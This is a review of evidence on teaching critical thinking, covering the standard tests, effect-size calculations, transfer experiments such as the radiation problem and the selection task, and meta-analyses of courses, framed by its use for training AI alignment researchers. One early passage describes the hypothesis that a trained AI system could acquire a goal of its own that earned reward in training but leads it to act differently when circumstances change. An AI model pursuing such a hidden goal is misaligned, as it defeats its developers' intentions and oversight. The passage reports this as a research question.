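# Teaching critical thinking, argument mapping and philosophical reasoning: what the evidence shows

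## What is taught, how it is tested and how gains are measured

Critical thinking is careful thinking directed at a goal, usually deciding what to believe or do. The American philosopher John Dewey proposed it as an aim of education in 1910, mostly under the name "reflective thinking". California's state university system has required every undergraduate to take a course in it since 1980. Such courses are taught in the hope that practising on classroom arguments will help students reason better about problems the class never covered.

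Whether teaching can improve reasoning matters to people who train researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems safe and keep them doing what people intend. Experiments and proofs can't settle some of the questions in that field, at least not by the time someone has to take a view, so quality control depends mostly on the researchers' own judgment of arguments. A training programme would therefore want to know which courses, if any, sharpen that judgment, and by how much. If none do, the programme might do better to spend its time on selecting people or teaching them the subject.

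### Skill and willingness

Robert Ennis, who wrote several of the standard tests of critical thinking, defines it as "reasonable, reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do", and he has collected more than a dozen other definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* treats the definitions as rival versions of one idea, which excludes jumping at the first answer, suspending judgment indefinitely, arguing from an ideology one never questions, and running an algorithm. Some definitions cover only the appraisal of other people's arguments, some only the building of one's own, and some both. In most studies of training, the term means whatever the study's test measures, which is mainly the appraisal of arguments.

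People who can think critically do not always do so. The usual terms for the ability and the inclination to use it are skills and dispositions; the psychologist Kuncel (2011), in *Measurement and Meaning of Critical Thinking*, calls them "can do" and "will do". Bensley (2023), in *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs*, gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, the inventor of Sherlock Holmes, who was rightly sceptical of a new theory of tuberculosis, yet believed that a medium had put him in touch with his dead son and that children had photographed fairies.

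Peter Facione reported results for almost 8,000 American students who took both a skills test and a questionnaire on dispositions such as open-mindedness and truth-seeking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* describes the correlation between the scores as statistically significant but weak, and concludes that teachers who want to improve both skills and dispositions will have to teach both. The questionnaire is imperfect, because most people can guess which answers make them look open-minded. Even so, a course that raises scores on a skills test may leave students no more inclined to use the skill when nobody is testing them.

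### Conceptual alignment work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. They can check some work by experiment and some by mathematical proof. They can check the rest, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't get to see the right answer afterwards. His standard examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, but part of alignment research is conceptual too.

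One such question is whether an AI system trained by rewarding the behaviour its developers want could end up with a goal of its own, one that happened to earn high reward during training but leads to different behaviour when circumstances change. When Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019, readers had to weigh it by argument. They had to judge whether training favours such goals over the intended one, whether "goal" is a clear enough notion to support the reasoning, and whether the conclusion follows. Experiments on later models have since made parts of such questions testable, but researchers had to decide what to work on before then.

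Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how it can be checked, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside his definition because physicists could test it. He thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, and points to how long disagreements last in philosophy, politics and ethics. He also allows that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which arguments are good, even where they disagree about the answers. Alignment offers less basis for judging work because the field is young, few experts can give feedback, and they disagree about which existing research is good. There is therefore no answer key for marking trainees' work, so anyone who wants to measure the effect of training has to borrow a test with known answers from elsewhere.

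### The tests

Six such tests matter most. The first four below are commercial, and *Assessing Critical Thinking in Higher Education* (Liu, Frankel and Roohr, 2014) gives their format. Of the other two, one is used for law school admission in the United States and the other for research on judgment.

| Test | Format | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST) | 34 multiple-choice items, 45 minutes | Analysis, evaluation, inference, deduction, induction |
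| Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal | 80 multiple-choice items, up to an hour; shorter forms have 40 | Inference, assumptions, deduction, interpretation, evaluating arguments |
| Cornell Critical Thinking Test | 71 or 52 multiple-choice items, depending on level; 50 minutes | Induction, deduction, credibility of sources, assumptions |
| Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment | 25 everyday scenarios, with or without written answers; 20 to 80 minutes | Verbal reasoning, argument, hypothesis testing, uncertainty, decisions |
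| LSAT Logical Reasoning | About 25 multiple-choice items in a 35-minute section | Short arguments: flaws, assumptions, what would strengthen or weaken them |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Three short sums in the original version | Resisting a quick wrong answer |

An invented LSAT-style question might read: "Last year the city's libraries began opening in the evening and lent 15 percent more books than the year before. The longer hours must have caused the rise. Which fact, if true, most weakens the argument?" One option is that some readers dislike going out at night. Another is that libraries in neighbouring towns, which kept their old hours, also lent 15 percent more. The second is correct because it supplies the comparison that the argument lacks.

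The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions that tend to prompt a quick but wrong answer. For example, a kettle and a cup cost $44 together, and the kettle costs $40 more than the cup. How much does the cup cost? Most people first think of $4, but the answer is $2, and the arithmetic is easy for anyone who stops to check.

How useful a score is depends on the test's reliability and validity. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results across its items, its versions or repeated sittings. It is valid for a given use if the evidence supports interpreting its scores in the way that use requires. A test can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too few is consistent but wrong.

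Reliability is a problem for these tests, especially when they report separate scores for separate skills. The makers of the CCTST reported reliabilities of .68 to .70, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Leppa, working independently, found only .21 to .51 for its subscales, and Loo and Thorpe found .17 to .74 for those of the Watson-Glaser. Liu and colleagues cite a review by Ku, which found that researchers with no tie to a test tend to report lower reliability than its makers do. A claim that a course improved "inference" but not "deduction" therefore deserves little trust, while a total score averaged over a whole class is more reliable. The original Cognitive Reflection Test is also imprecise because it has only three items, so one lucky answer raises a person's score by a third of the scale.

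Multiple-choice tests are also limited because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Written answers come closer to real reasoning, but they cost far more to mark, and markers disagree. Language models may lower that cost. For *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2026), Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues had people score school essays on six subskills, such as the handling of counterarguments, then tested how well several models could reproduce the scores. A small open model that the team had trained on the human scores did best, though it struggled when the differences between neighbouring score levels were subtle.

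### Overlap with general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests of critical thinking. Psychologists call whatever lies behind this "general intelligence". Kuncel pooled 19 correlations, covering 6,461 people, between critical thinking tests and ability tests such as the SAT, the American college admission test, and found an average of .48. In five studies with 1,507 people, different critical thinking tests correlated with one another at only .41. For comparison, the SAT's reading and writing tests correlate at .71. *Critical Analytic Thinking Skills* (Elson, Hartman and colleagues, 2018) collects figures showing that the Watson-Glaser critical thinking test correlates at .53 with Raven's matrices, a test of pattern reasoning without words, and at .52 with the WAIS, a standard IQ test.

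Part of the low agreement comes from measurement error, which lowers every correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If critical thinking tests have a reliability of .70 and the SAT one of .90 (both rough assumptions), the correlation between two critical thinking tests rises from .41 to .59, and the correlation between a critical thinking test and the SAT rises from .48 to .60. Two critical thinking tests would then have about as much in common with each other as either has with the SAT, which is some evidence against the view that critical thinking tests measure one distinct thing.

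Bensley argues that critical thinking differs from general ability. In the studies he reviews, susceptibility to several well-known biases, including judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side, did not correlate with SAT scores, although other thinking errors did. In another study, people with higher Halpern scores reported fewer mishaps (r = −.33) from a list of 134, such as posting a message they later regretted. This correlation is modest, but the scores helped predict mishaps even after controlling for general ability, a control that Liu and colleagues had noted was missing from an earlier study by Butler.

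A skill can be correlated with intelligence and still improve with teaching, so the overlap between critical thinking and intelligence matters less when asking whether training works. Kuncel gives the example of nursing. Students with high SAT scores learn more in nursing school, but no hospital would let them treat patients without that training. When the same people take a test twice, their general ability stays much the same, so it cannot by itself explain a gain. When a study compares different people, ability may explain most of the difference in their scores.

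### Effect sizes

Two points on the CCTST and two points on the Watson-Glaser are not the same amount. To compare results across tests, researchers divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The result is the effect size:

d = (mean of trained group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is normally pooled, combining the spread within each of the two groups. The variant g is d with a slight downward correction for small samples.

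Suppose students average 20.5 out of 34 on the CCTST at the end of a course, a comparison group averages 18.5, and the standard deviation in each group is 5. The effect size is then d = (20.5 − 18.5) / 5 = 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student scores higher than about 66 percent of the comparison group.

Many studies have no comparison group and report only how far one class moved between two sittings. The top of the fraction is then the average gain, and there are two candidates for the bottom: the standard deviation of the raw scores, or that of the gains. The second depends on how closely the two sittings correlate (r):

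SD of gains = √(SD before² + SD after² − 2 × r × SD before × SD after)

Take a gain of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5 at both sittings:

| Correlation between sittings | SD of gains | Gain ÷ SD of raw scores | Gain ÷ SD of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| .80 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| .90 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The average student learned the same amount in every row. Dividing by the spread of gains makes the effect size larger when students' gains are more uniform, and if every student gained exactly two points it would be infinite. Only the version that uses the spread of raw scores can be compared with the d from a two-group study, so it helps to check which version a paper used before judging its result.

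The effect size also depends on who is in the sample. Students at a selective university vary less than students in general, and if their standard deviation is 3 instead of 5, the same two-point gain is an effect size of 0.67 instead of 0.4. For these reasons, differences between the gains on the CCTST and on LSAT questions in argument mapping courses need careful interpretation.

### Near and far transfer

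Someone who has worked through the library item may have learned to ask what happened in places where nothing changed. Near transfer is using this skill on a task much like the practised one, such as a multiple-choice question about bus timetables and passenger numbers. Far transfer is using it when the subject, form, setting or time differs. For example, half a year later the same person might read a long paper on AI risk and notice that the argument lacks a comparison, without being given options or told that there is a flaw to find. The distinction is a matter of degree, and a task can be near in one respect and far in another.

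Training researchers care most about far transfer. Most course evaluations use one of the tests above, so how far their results generalize depends on how closely the lessons resembled the test. Kuncel complains that the two are often very similar, so it is unclear whether students gained a skill or just knowledge that helps on that test. He would find a gain compelling only if it predicted something important outside the test, couldn't be explained by growth in general ability, and was worth more than the same effort put into, say, writing. As of 2011 he knew of no study that had shown the first or third.

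### What each kind of study can establish

A before-and-after study tests one class at the start and end of a course. It can show that scores rose, but not why. Students may do better because they have seen the test before, or because they would have improved over a term at university anyway. This design can also underestimate gains. Jacobs found Form B of the CCTST significantly harder than Form A, so a class that takes A first and B second will seem to have learned less than it did. Students' effort can also change between tests, since the results have few consequences for them.

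A quasi-experiment adds a group that did not take the course. If the course group's score rises from 18.5 to 20.5 while the other group's rises from 18.5 to 19.3, the course accounts for at most 1.2 of the 2 points gained, and the effect size falls from 0.40 to 0.24. This comparison corrects for practice and ordinary growth if both groups would have improved equally without the course. But people who sign up for a course on reasoning may be keener on reasoning, and keen people may improve faster whatever they take. Matching the groups on their first scores helps with this selection effect but does not remove it, because two students with equal scores can still differ in how much they want to learn.

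In a randomized trial, researchers assign the training at random. The groups then differ in motivation, ability and unmeasured traits only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Randomized trials therefore give the best evidence that a course caused a gain. They can still mislead, for instance if many people drop out of one group, or if researchers assign a few whole schools but analyze the results as though they had assigned thousands of pupils individually. Even a flawless trial shows only near transfer if its test resembles the lessons.

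A university or testing company may hold entry and exit scores for many thousands of students in every subject, covering years of study that no experimenter could assign at random. These records can show whether philosophy students, for example, finish further ahead of other students than they began. But they contain little about what anyone was taught, and the students chose their own subjects. Analysts can adjust for SAT scores at entry, which removes much of the difference in ability, but the records don't measure a liking for argument, which may be why some people choose philosophy.

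## Theory and laboratory studies: one general skill or many separate ones

Teachers long assumed that studying a hard abstract subject trains the mind for everything else, a belief psychologists call the theory of formal discipline. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett traces it to Plato, who thought that arithmetic made even slow pupils quicker. A general course in critical thinking depends on the more modest belief that the principles of good argument are much the same in every subject, and that students who learn them in one can use them in others. Philosophers of education debated this belief in the 1980s, decades after psychologists began running experiments on transfer in 1901.

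### The case for a general skill

Robert Ennis and the philosopher Harvey Siegel are the best-known defenders of the general view. They argue that some standards of reasoning apply to arguments on any subject, that people can learn these standards without studying any one subject in depth, and that people who have learned them will use them on new subjects. If all three claims are true, a separate course in reasoning should improve students' reasoning in nearly every subject.

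The first premise is hard to deny, since assuming what you set out to prove is a mistake in both history and chemistry. Logic textbooks are some evidence for the second. The third is less secure because it concerns memory and attention. A student could know what a missing premise is and still not notice one while reading.

### The case for separate skills

The Canadian philosopher John McPeck had two objections to general critical thinking courses. His conceptual objection was that thinking is always about something, so nobody can think critically "in general", and a course that promises to teach this has no subject matter. Siegel replied that McPeck had confused an activity with its instances. Swimming, for example, always takes place in a particular body of water, but lessons in one pool still help people swim elsewhere.

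McPeck's stronger argument is that judging a reason takes knowledge of the field it belongs to, because what counts as a good reason differs between fields. A mathematician wants a proof, for example, while a historian weighs documents against one another. A generalist can accept this and still point out that some mistakes, such as circular argument, are mistakes in every field.

In 1989 Ennis separated these two claims from a third, from psychology, about how people's thinking depends on the domain they know. He saw valuable insights in the psychological claim and in the one about differing standards, but objected that "domain", "field" and "subject" were too vague. Unless we know whether physics is one domain or twenty, we can't tell when a skill is being used outside its domain. McPeck welcomed the attempt to clear this up in his reply, *Critical Thinking and Subject Specificity* (1990).

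In *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007), written for teachers, the psychologist Daniel Willingham argues that how people think is tied to what they are thinking about. Students who are often told to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that they should, but they won't be able to if they know little about the issue. MindShift, an education news site, reports his example of chess, in which experienced players judge a position with the help of the many positions they remember. He adds that readers who know nothing about a topic may not understand an author's claim, let alone evaluate it.

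Willingham (2019), in *How to teach critical thinking*, finds plenty of evidence that explicit instruction works but mixed evidence that the skills carry over to other problems. In one experiment he cites, psychology students who learned principles for evaluating research did better than a comparison group at evaluating psychological evidence. Both the lessons and the test were about psychology, so both sides of the debate can accept the result.

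Jerome Kagan, another psychologist, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Is Critical Thinking a General Talent?* that critical thinking can be taught only within a domain. His evidence is a handful of cases in which accomplished people judged something badly, much as Conan Doyle did when he believed in fairies. These cases show that skill in one domain doesn't always transfer to others by itself, but they don't show what would happen if someone tried to teach it across domains.

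In *Working Memory, Long-term Memory, and Instructional Design*, the educational psychologist John Sweller assumes that humans evolved to acquire generic mental skills without instruction, but did not evolve to learn what schools teach. He concludes that teachers should spend their time on domain-specific knowledge, because students will pick up the generic skills anyway. He has also made this argument with André Tricot.

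But some broadly useful rules don't seem to come naturally. Few people work out on their own that a rise in library lending proves little without a comparison, and the same rule applies to medicines and school reforms. Sweller could call this knowledge of a domain, research design. Much of his disagreement with the generalists would then be about what counts as a domain, which was Ennis's complaint.

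### A middle position, and what each view predicts

In *In Defence of Generalisation*, Davies (2013) argues that students need to learn both general principles and how particular disciplines use them. In an earlier exchange with Tim Moore, who favoured subject-specific teaching, Davies used the term "generalist–specifist fallacy" for the idea that teachers must choose between the two. Judging a drug trial, for example, takes both kinds of knowledge. Anyone can learn to ask "compared with what?", but it takes some medical knowledge to see that the comparison group was healthier to begin with.

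The three views lead to different expectations about what a general course will do:

| View | Short arguments about everyday matters | Arguments in a field the student knows | Arguments in an unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Clear gain | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Separate skills | Gain only if the test resembles the lessons | Little or none | None |
| General principles plus knowledge | Clear gain | Gain, if the student thinks of using the principle | Small gain: the student asks the right question but can't judge the answer |

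Most of the standard tests fall in the first column, so a gain on the CCTST is weak evidence against McPeck if the lessons resembled the test. If students made no gain even on a test that resembled their lessons, that would count against the generalists. Comparisons of general courses with courses taught inside a subject, which later meta-analyses pool, are more informative. Tests in fields that students had never studied would be too.

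### Estimating areas and marking words

The first well-known experiments tested estimation rather than argument. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, the American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise estimating areas, lengths or weights, usually telling them the true value after each guess. They tested the same people on other sizes, shapes or objects before and after the practice. Some individual results are below. A figure of 25 means that errors shrank to a quarter of their earlier size, and a figure above 100 means that they grew.

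| Person | Practised on | Error left on practised task (%) | Tested on | Error left on test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W. | Lines of 0.5 to 1.5 inches | 22 | Lines of 6 to 12 inches | 147 |
| T. | Lines of 0.5 to 1.5 inches | 25 | Lines of 6 to 12 inches | 100 |
| N. | Lines of 6 to 12 inches | 10 | Lines of 15 to 24 inches | 81 |
| C. | Lines of 6 to 12 inches | 24 | Lines of 15 to 24 inches | 29 |
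| W. | Weights of 40 to 120 grams | 51 | Everyday objects of similar weight | 38 |
| T. | Weights of 40 to 120 grams | 59 | Everyday objects of similar weight | 87 |

Transfer ranged from nearly complete to negative, meaning that practice on one task made performance on another worse. Thorndike and Woodworth reasoned that if practice strengthened a general power of discrimination, everyone should have benefited, since everyone trained in the same way. They concluded that practice helps with a new task only when the two tasks share specific elements, such as a habit or a mental standard. For example, one participant, N., hardly knew how big a square centimetre was. After she spent two minutes looking at a few sample areas, her average error on four test shapes fell from 22.7 to 8.8 square centimetres. Another 28 rounds of practice reduced it only to 6.0.

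In a companion paper, Thorndike and Woodworth had people mark particular kinds of word on a printed page. After about 250 minutes of practice marking English verbs, one participant, W., was 30 percent faster and made half as many errors. When he marked other parts of speech, he was 3 percent faster, but his errors rose from 15 to 50.

The experimenters called their own work rough. They trained only a few people, the tests before and after training were not always equally hard, and they did not try to calculate the reliability of most individual results. There is also little principle to learn in judging the length of a line, so the results bear only indirectly on courses in reasoning. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett later complained in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that psychologists had rejected formal discipline on "rather scant evidence".

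### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a problem whose solution depends on a principle. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one student in ten thinks of this without help.

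Before seeing the problem, students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he divides his army into groups that converge along different roads. In one experiment the students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall. Some then read that one of the stories might offer a hint, and 11 out of 12 of them found the converging rays. Among students who weren't told this, 3 out of 15 did, and probably only one of the three had used the story.

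Both groups had remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 details. So the students without a hint knew the story and, judging by the other group, could have applied it, but they didn't think to use it. When the fortress story was the only one students had to memorise, 43 percent found the solution before any hint and 76 percent had found it by the end. Starting on the problem before reading the story made no difference.

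These were small experiments with a single target problem, and a memory test may encourage people to attend to a story's wording rather than its point. But the pattern has held up. Pedone, Hummel and Holyoak (2001) report that typically about 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story, 30 percent with a story but no hint, and a further 50 percent after a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also replicated the benefit of the hint. However, Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had left a puzzle unsolved sometimes used an analogous clue they saw later without anyone pointing it out.

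The usual explanation is that certain features people register as they read a problem cue their memory of earlier problems (Novick and Holyoak, 1991). A problem about tumours and rays reminds them of hospitals rather than generals. The two problems share a relation, in that a force has to be weak on the way and strong at the target, but readers seldom describe a problem to themselves in those terms until they have nearly solved it. Similarly, a student who learned about missing premises from an article on rents could fail to apply the lesson to a chemistry paper, because nothing in the paper reminds her of rents.

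A good analogy can also keep people from suggesting other solutions. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 28 percent of the students who had read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays. Only 2 percent of those given the fortress story did, perhaps because they already had an answer.

### A logic course and the selection task

A closer test of the generalists' hopes uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Which must you turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone, and typically fewer than one in ten get it right.

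Introductory logic courses teach that "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is not. Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) tested students on problems requiring this principle at the beginning and end of a semester-long course. The average score rose by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the laboratory, neither a short lesson on the abstract rule nor worked examples improved performance alone, but the two together did. The students seem to have learned the rule without learning to recognise when it applies.

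But people do much better when the rule is about permission. If the rule is "anyone drinking beer must be at least 18" and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, Cheng and Holyoak (1985) explain this by a schema, a set of rules for a broad type of situation. People could instead just be remembering how bars work, so Cheng and Holyoak also tested a rule with no familiar content, which said that people must meet a condition before taking an action. Around 60 percent solved it, against about 20 percent for an arbitrary rule about cards.

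Schemas can also be taught. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of funded research, lessons in them improved reasoning both immediately and a week or two later, while lessons in formal rules did not help even immediately.

These results count against the strong generalist claim that learning a formal rule is enough. They give McPeck little support either, since permission is not a school subject and the same schema covers bars, visas and building regulations. People seem able to learn fairly abstract rules, provided the rules come in a form they can match to situations.

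A poor result on a card puzzle does not prove that logic courses are worthless. In *Who Benefits From a Foundational Logic Course?*, Quintana and Schunn (2019) followed almost 15,000 undergraduates who had started in science or health fields at one university. They compared how students' grades changed after an introductory logic course with how other students' grades changed over the same period. Grades improved after the course, especially for students who had begun with weak academic records. But the students had chosen to take logic, so selection could explain some of the improvement, and grades depend on more than reasoning.

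### How far is far?

Researchers disagree about whether transfer is rare or common partly because they mean different things by it. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, cite one author who finds hardly any evidence of transfer and another who thinks it is everywhere if one knows where to look. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, proposed describing each case of transfer along nine dimensions, six of which concern the setting.

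Suppose a student learns in class to spot a missing premise in a newspaper editorial. The editorial argues that the city should ban electric scooters from a park because two people were hurt there. The missing premise is that a ban would prevent such injuries. Eight months later, at work, she reads a technical paper arguing that a new drug will prevent heart attacks because it lowers cholesterol. Here the missing premise is that lowering cholesterol with this drug prevents heart attacks.

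| Dimension | When she learned it | When she needs it | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | City politics | Pharmacology | Far |
| Physical context | Classroom | Office | Fairly far |
| Time | Spring | Eight months later | Far |
| Purpose | An exercise for credit | Deciding whether to rely on a result | Far |
| Social context | With a partner | Alone | Fairly far |
| Modality | Reading | Reading | Near |

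The remaining dimensions concern what she has to transfer. She has learned a general principle rather than a fixed routine, and success means judging the paper better, not faster. She also has to rely more on her memory than she did in class, where the teacher said that a premise was missing and she only had to find it. Now she has to remember the idea of a missing premise, recognise that it applies, and use it.

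That last difference is the one between Gick and Holyoak's groups with and without a hint. It also affects how to interpret the standard tests, because test-takers who are asked which assumption an argument depends on have already been given a hint to look for one.

Barnett and Ceci conclude that estimating a single effect size for "far transfer" is misguided. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but nobody has tested some other important conditions.

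### What helps people notice

The best-supported remedy is to have learners compare examples. Someone who studies only the fortress story may remember it as a story about soldiers. If she also reads about firefighters who surround a blaze with many small hoses, and has to say what the two stories have in common, she is more likely to arrive at the idea of converging forces. In Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people attempted the radiation problem first without a hint and then with one. Those who had drawn a better general description from the earlier stories were more likely to transfer the solution.

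Comparing cases also works with more practical material. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught novices negotiation strategies through written cases. Those who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately, and more help with the comparison increased transfer further. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer, and note that learners often meet cases one at a time. Gray and Holyoak add that a schema becomes easier to apply unprompted as learners see more examples.

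Chen, Yanowitz and Daehler (1995) noted that an abstract principle alone often fails to improve children's problem solving, and examined whether concrete examples could make it useful. Pedone and colleagues found that adults rarely thought of using a plain diagram of converging lines, but did so more often when a sentence stating the principle came with it. Naming the principle may also help. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are especially likely to retain a shared structure if it has a label. This is some reason to teach terms such as "missing premise" or "selection effect" alongside several examples from different subjects.

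Explicit cues are the most direct remedy, as the radiation experiments showed, but somebody has to supply them. The Lookstein Center's *Teaching Transfer* dismisses the hope that transfer will happen by itself as the "Bo Peep" theory, after the nursery rhyme in which the lost sheep come home if left alone. In class, a teacher can say that last week's idea applies to this week's text. Elsewhere, students have to prompt themselves, for instance by asking what else would have to be true for the conclusion of each important argument to follow. The student with the drug paper could find the missing premise that way, but she would still need to know something about cholesterol to judge whether it is true.

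## Meta-analyses of critical thinking courses

The experiments with rays and cards mostly dealt with one principle at a time, but a critical thinking course covers many, often over months. The result of any one course may be due to a gifted teacher, an easy test or luck. A meta-analysis tries to reduce this problem by pooling many studies. Researchers search for every study that meets conditions they set in advance, convert each result to an effect size and take an average.

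The average normally gives larger studies more weight, because chance distorts them less. The standard error of an effect size is the amount by which chance typically throws it off. For two equal groups it is about 2/√N, where N is the total number of students. In the simplest method, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Here are three invented studies:

| Study | Students | Effect size | Standard error | Weight |
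|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 10 |
| B | 200 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 50 |
| C | 400 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 |

The plain average is 0.43, but the weighted average is (10 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.20) / 160 = 0.27. This weighting assumes that every course has the same true effect. If the true effects differ, analysts often use a random-effects model, which makes the weights more equal and would put the average here between 0.27 and 0.43. Neither method corrects a flaw that all the studies share. For example, if none of them had a comparison group, the average would count students' ordinary growth as an effect of the course.

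### The average effect of a course

Abrami and colleagues (2008), in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, pooled 117 studies with 20,698 participants, from primary school pupils to adults. The studies yielded 161 effect sizes averaging 0.341, which puts the average trained student ahead of about 63 percent of the comparison group.

The effects ranged widely, from −1.0 to +2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.610. If they were normally distributed around their mean of 0.341, zero would lie 0.341 / 0.610 = 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and about 29 percent of effects would be negative. A negative effect does not necessarily mean that a course did harm, because the comparison group may have improved more.

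Part of that spread is sampling error, because results from small studies would vary even if every course worked equally well. If the typical study had 40 students, its standard error would be 0.32. Subtracting the variance due to chance would then leave a standard deviation of √(0.610² − 0.32²) = 0.52 for the true effects. On a bell curve, about 26 percent of them would still be negative, though this is only a rough guide because the real distribution has a long tail of large effects. Still, a college that starts a new course can't count on the average effect.

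The same team published a larger meta-analysis, *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, in 2015. Its main result was an average effect size of 0.30, based on 341 effects on standardized tests of general critical thinking, according to *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one nearly 60 percent of the time.

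The 341 effects come only from studies with a comparison group. Before narrowing the collection, the team had compared designs:

| Design | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| One group, tested before and after | 0.39 | 363 |
| Quasi-experiment | 0.33 | 361 |
| Randomized experiment | 0.30 | 128 |

The designs rank as expected if practice, ordinary growth and selection inflated the results of the weaker ones, but the differences are small. In 2008, the averages for the three designs ranged from 0.31 to 0.36, too close to distinguish. Weak designs therefore probably don't account for most of the average gain.

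But some randomized studies are weak too. In *Does explicit teaching of critical thinking improve critical thinking skills*, El Soufi and See point out that an experimenter who randomly assigns two whole classes has a sample of two, however many students are in each class. One class may have the better teacher, and random assignment can't even that out with only two classes. When they graded 36 studies of university students learning English, they found the best evidence for explicit lessons in general critical thinking, but most of the studies were too small or too flawed for a firm conclusion.

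### General courses and courses within a subject

Both meta-analyses used Ennis's 1989 classification, which divides courses into four types. A general course teaches the principles of reasoning apart from any school subject. Riesenmy and colleagues, for example, taught 70 children in St. Louis to play four roles in solving a problem: defining the task, planning, monitoring and challenging. "Infusion" teaches the principles explicitly within a subject, as when an Israeli project taught 12-year-olds to isolate variables and spot hidden assumptions in biology. "Immersion" gives students demanding work in the subject but leaves the principles unstated. A mixed course combines subject teaching with a separate strand on general principles, for example by teaching formal logic alongside English and algebra.

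In 2008 mixed courses did significantly better than all the others, and immersion did significantly worse. Clearing House Unterricht's table of the 2015 results shows a much flatter picture:

| Type of course | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.26 | 44 |
| Infusion | 0.29 | 152 |
| Immersion | 0.23 | 61 |
| Mixed | 0.38 | 84 |

These differences were not statistically significant. Mixed courses again did best, which fits Davies's view that students need both general principles and practice using them. But general courses did about as well as infusion courses, and students who never heard the principles stated gained nearly as much as those who did.

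This gives generalists some support, since courses tied to no subject raised scores on general tests. McPeck's followers can answer that those tests may have resembled the lessons. They can also cite the 2015 meta-analysis, where the average effect was 0.57 (from 97 effects) on tests of critical thinking about the subject taught, compared with 0.30 on general tests. Students therefore seem to gain most in what they practised. But the two averages come partly from different studies, and the subject tests may have matched the lessons more closely than the general tests did.

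A study that gives the same students both kinds of test avoids the first problem. In 2016 Tiruneh and colleagues compared two versions of an introductory course on electricity and magnetism, one of them redesigned to teach critical thinking. Students in the redesigned version did better on a test of critical thinking about physics but no better on the general Halpern test, which suggests near transfer without far transfer. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of Critical Thinking Instruction in Higher Education* (Tiruneh, Verburgh and Elen, 2014), found no evidence that any particular teaching strategy makes critical thinking skills transfer.

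### Dialogue, authentic problems and mentoring

The 2015 meta-analysis also sorted courses by whether they used dialogue, authentic problems or mentoring. Dialogue means discussion, often led by the teacher. Authentic problems include realistic cases, simulations and role-play. In mentoring, someone more experienced works with a student individually.

| Method | Average effect | Number of effects |
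|---|---|---|
| Authentic problems | 0.25 | 22 |
| Dialogue | 0.23 | 43 |
| Both | 0.32 | 45 |
| Both, plus mentoring | 0.57 | 19 |

The differences here were significant overall, but mentoring may not explain the gain of about 0.25, because courses were not randomly assigned to include it. Teachers who arrange mentoring may be more committed, have smaller classes or teach keener students, and any of these could raise scores without it. The estimate from the 19 effects is also imprecise. If they are as spread out as those of 2008, its margin of error runs from about 0.30 to 0.84.

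The same table shows that such comparisons can mislead. Courses lasting between an hour and two days had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for those lasting more than a semester. This probably doesn't mean that students learn less about reasoning the longer they study it. Short courses may look better because researchers supervise them closely and test students immediately on what they have just practised. The average for short courses was also based on only 13 effects, and the differences by duration were not significant.

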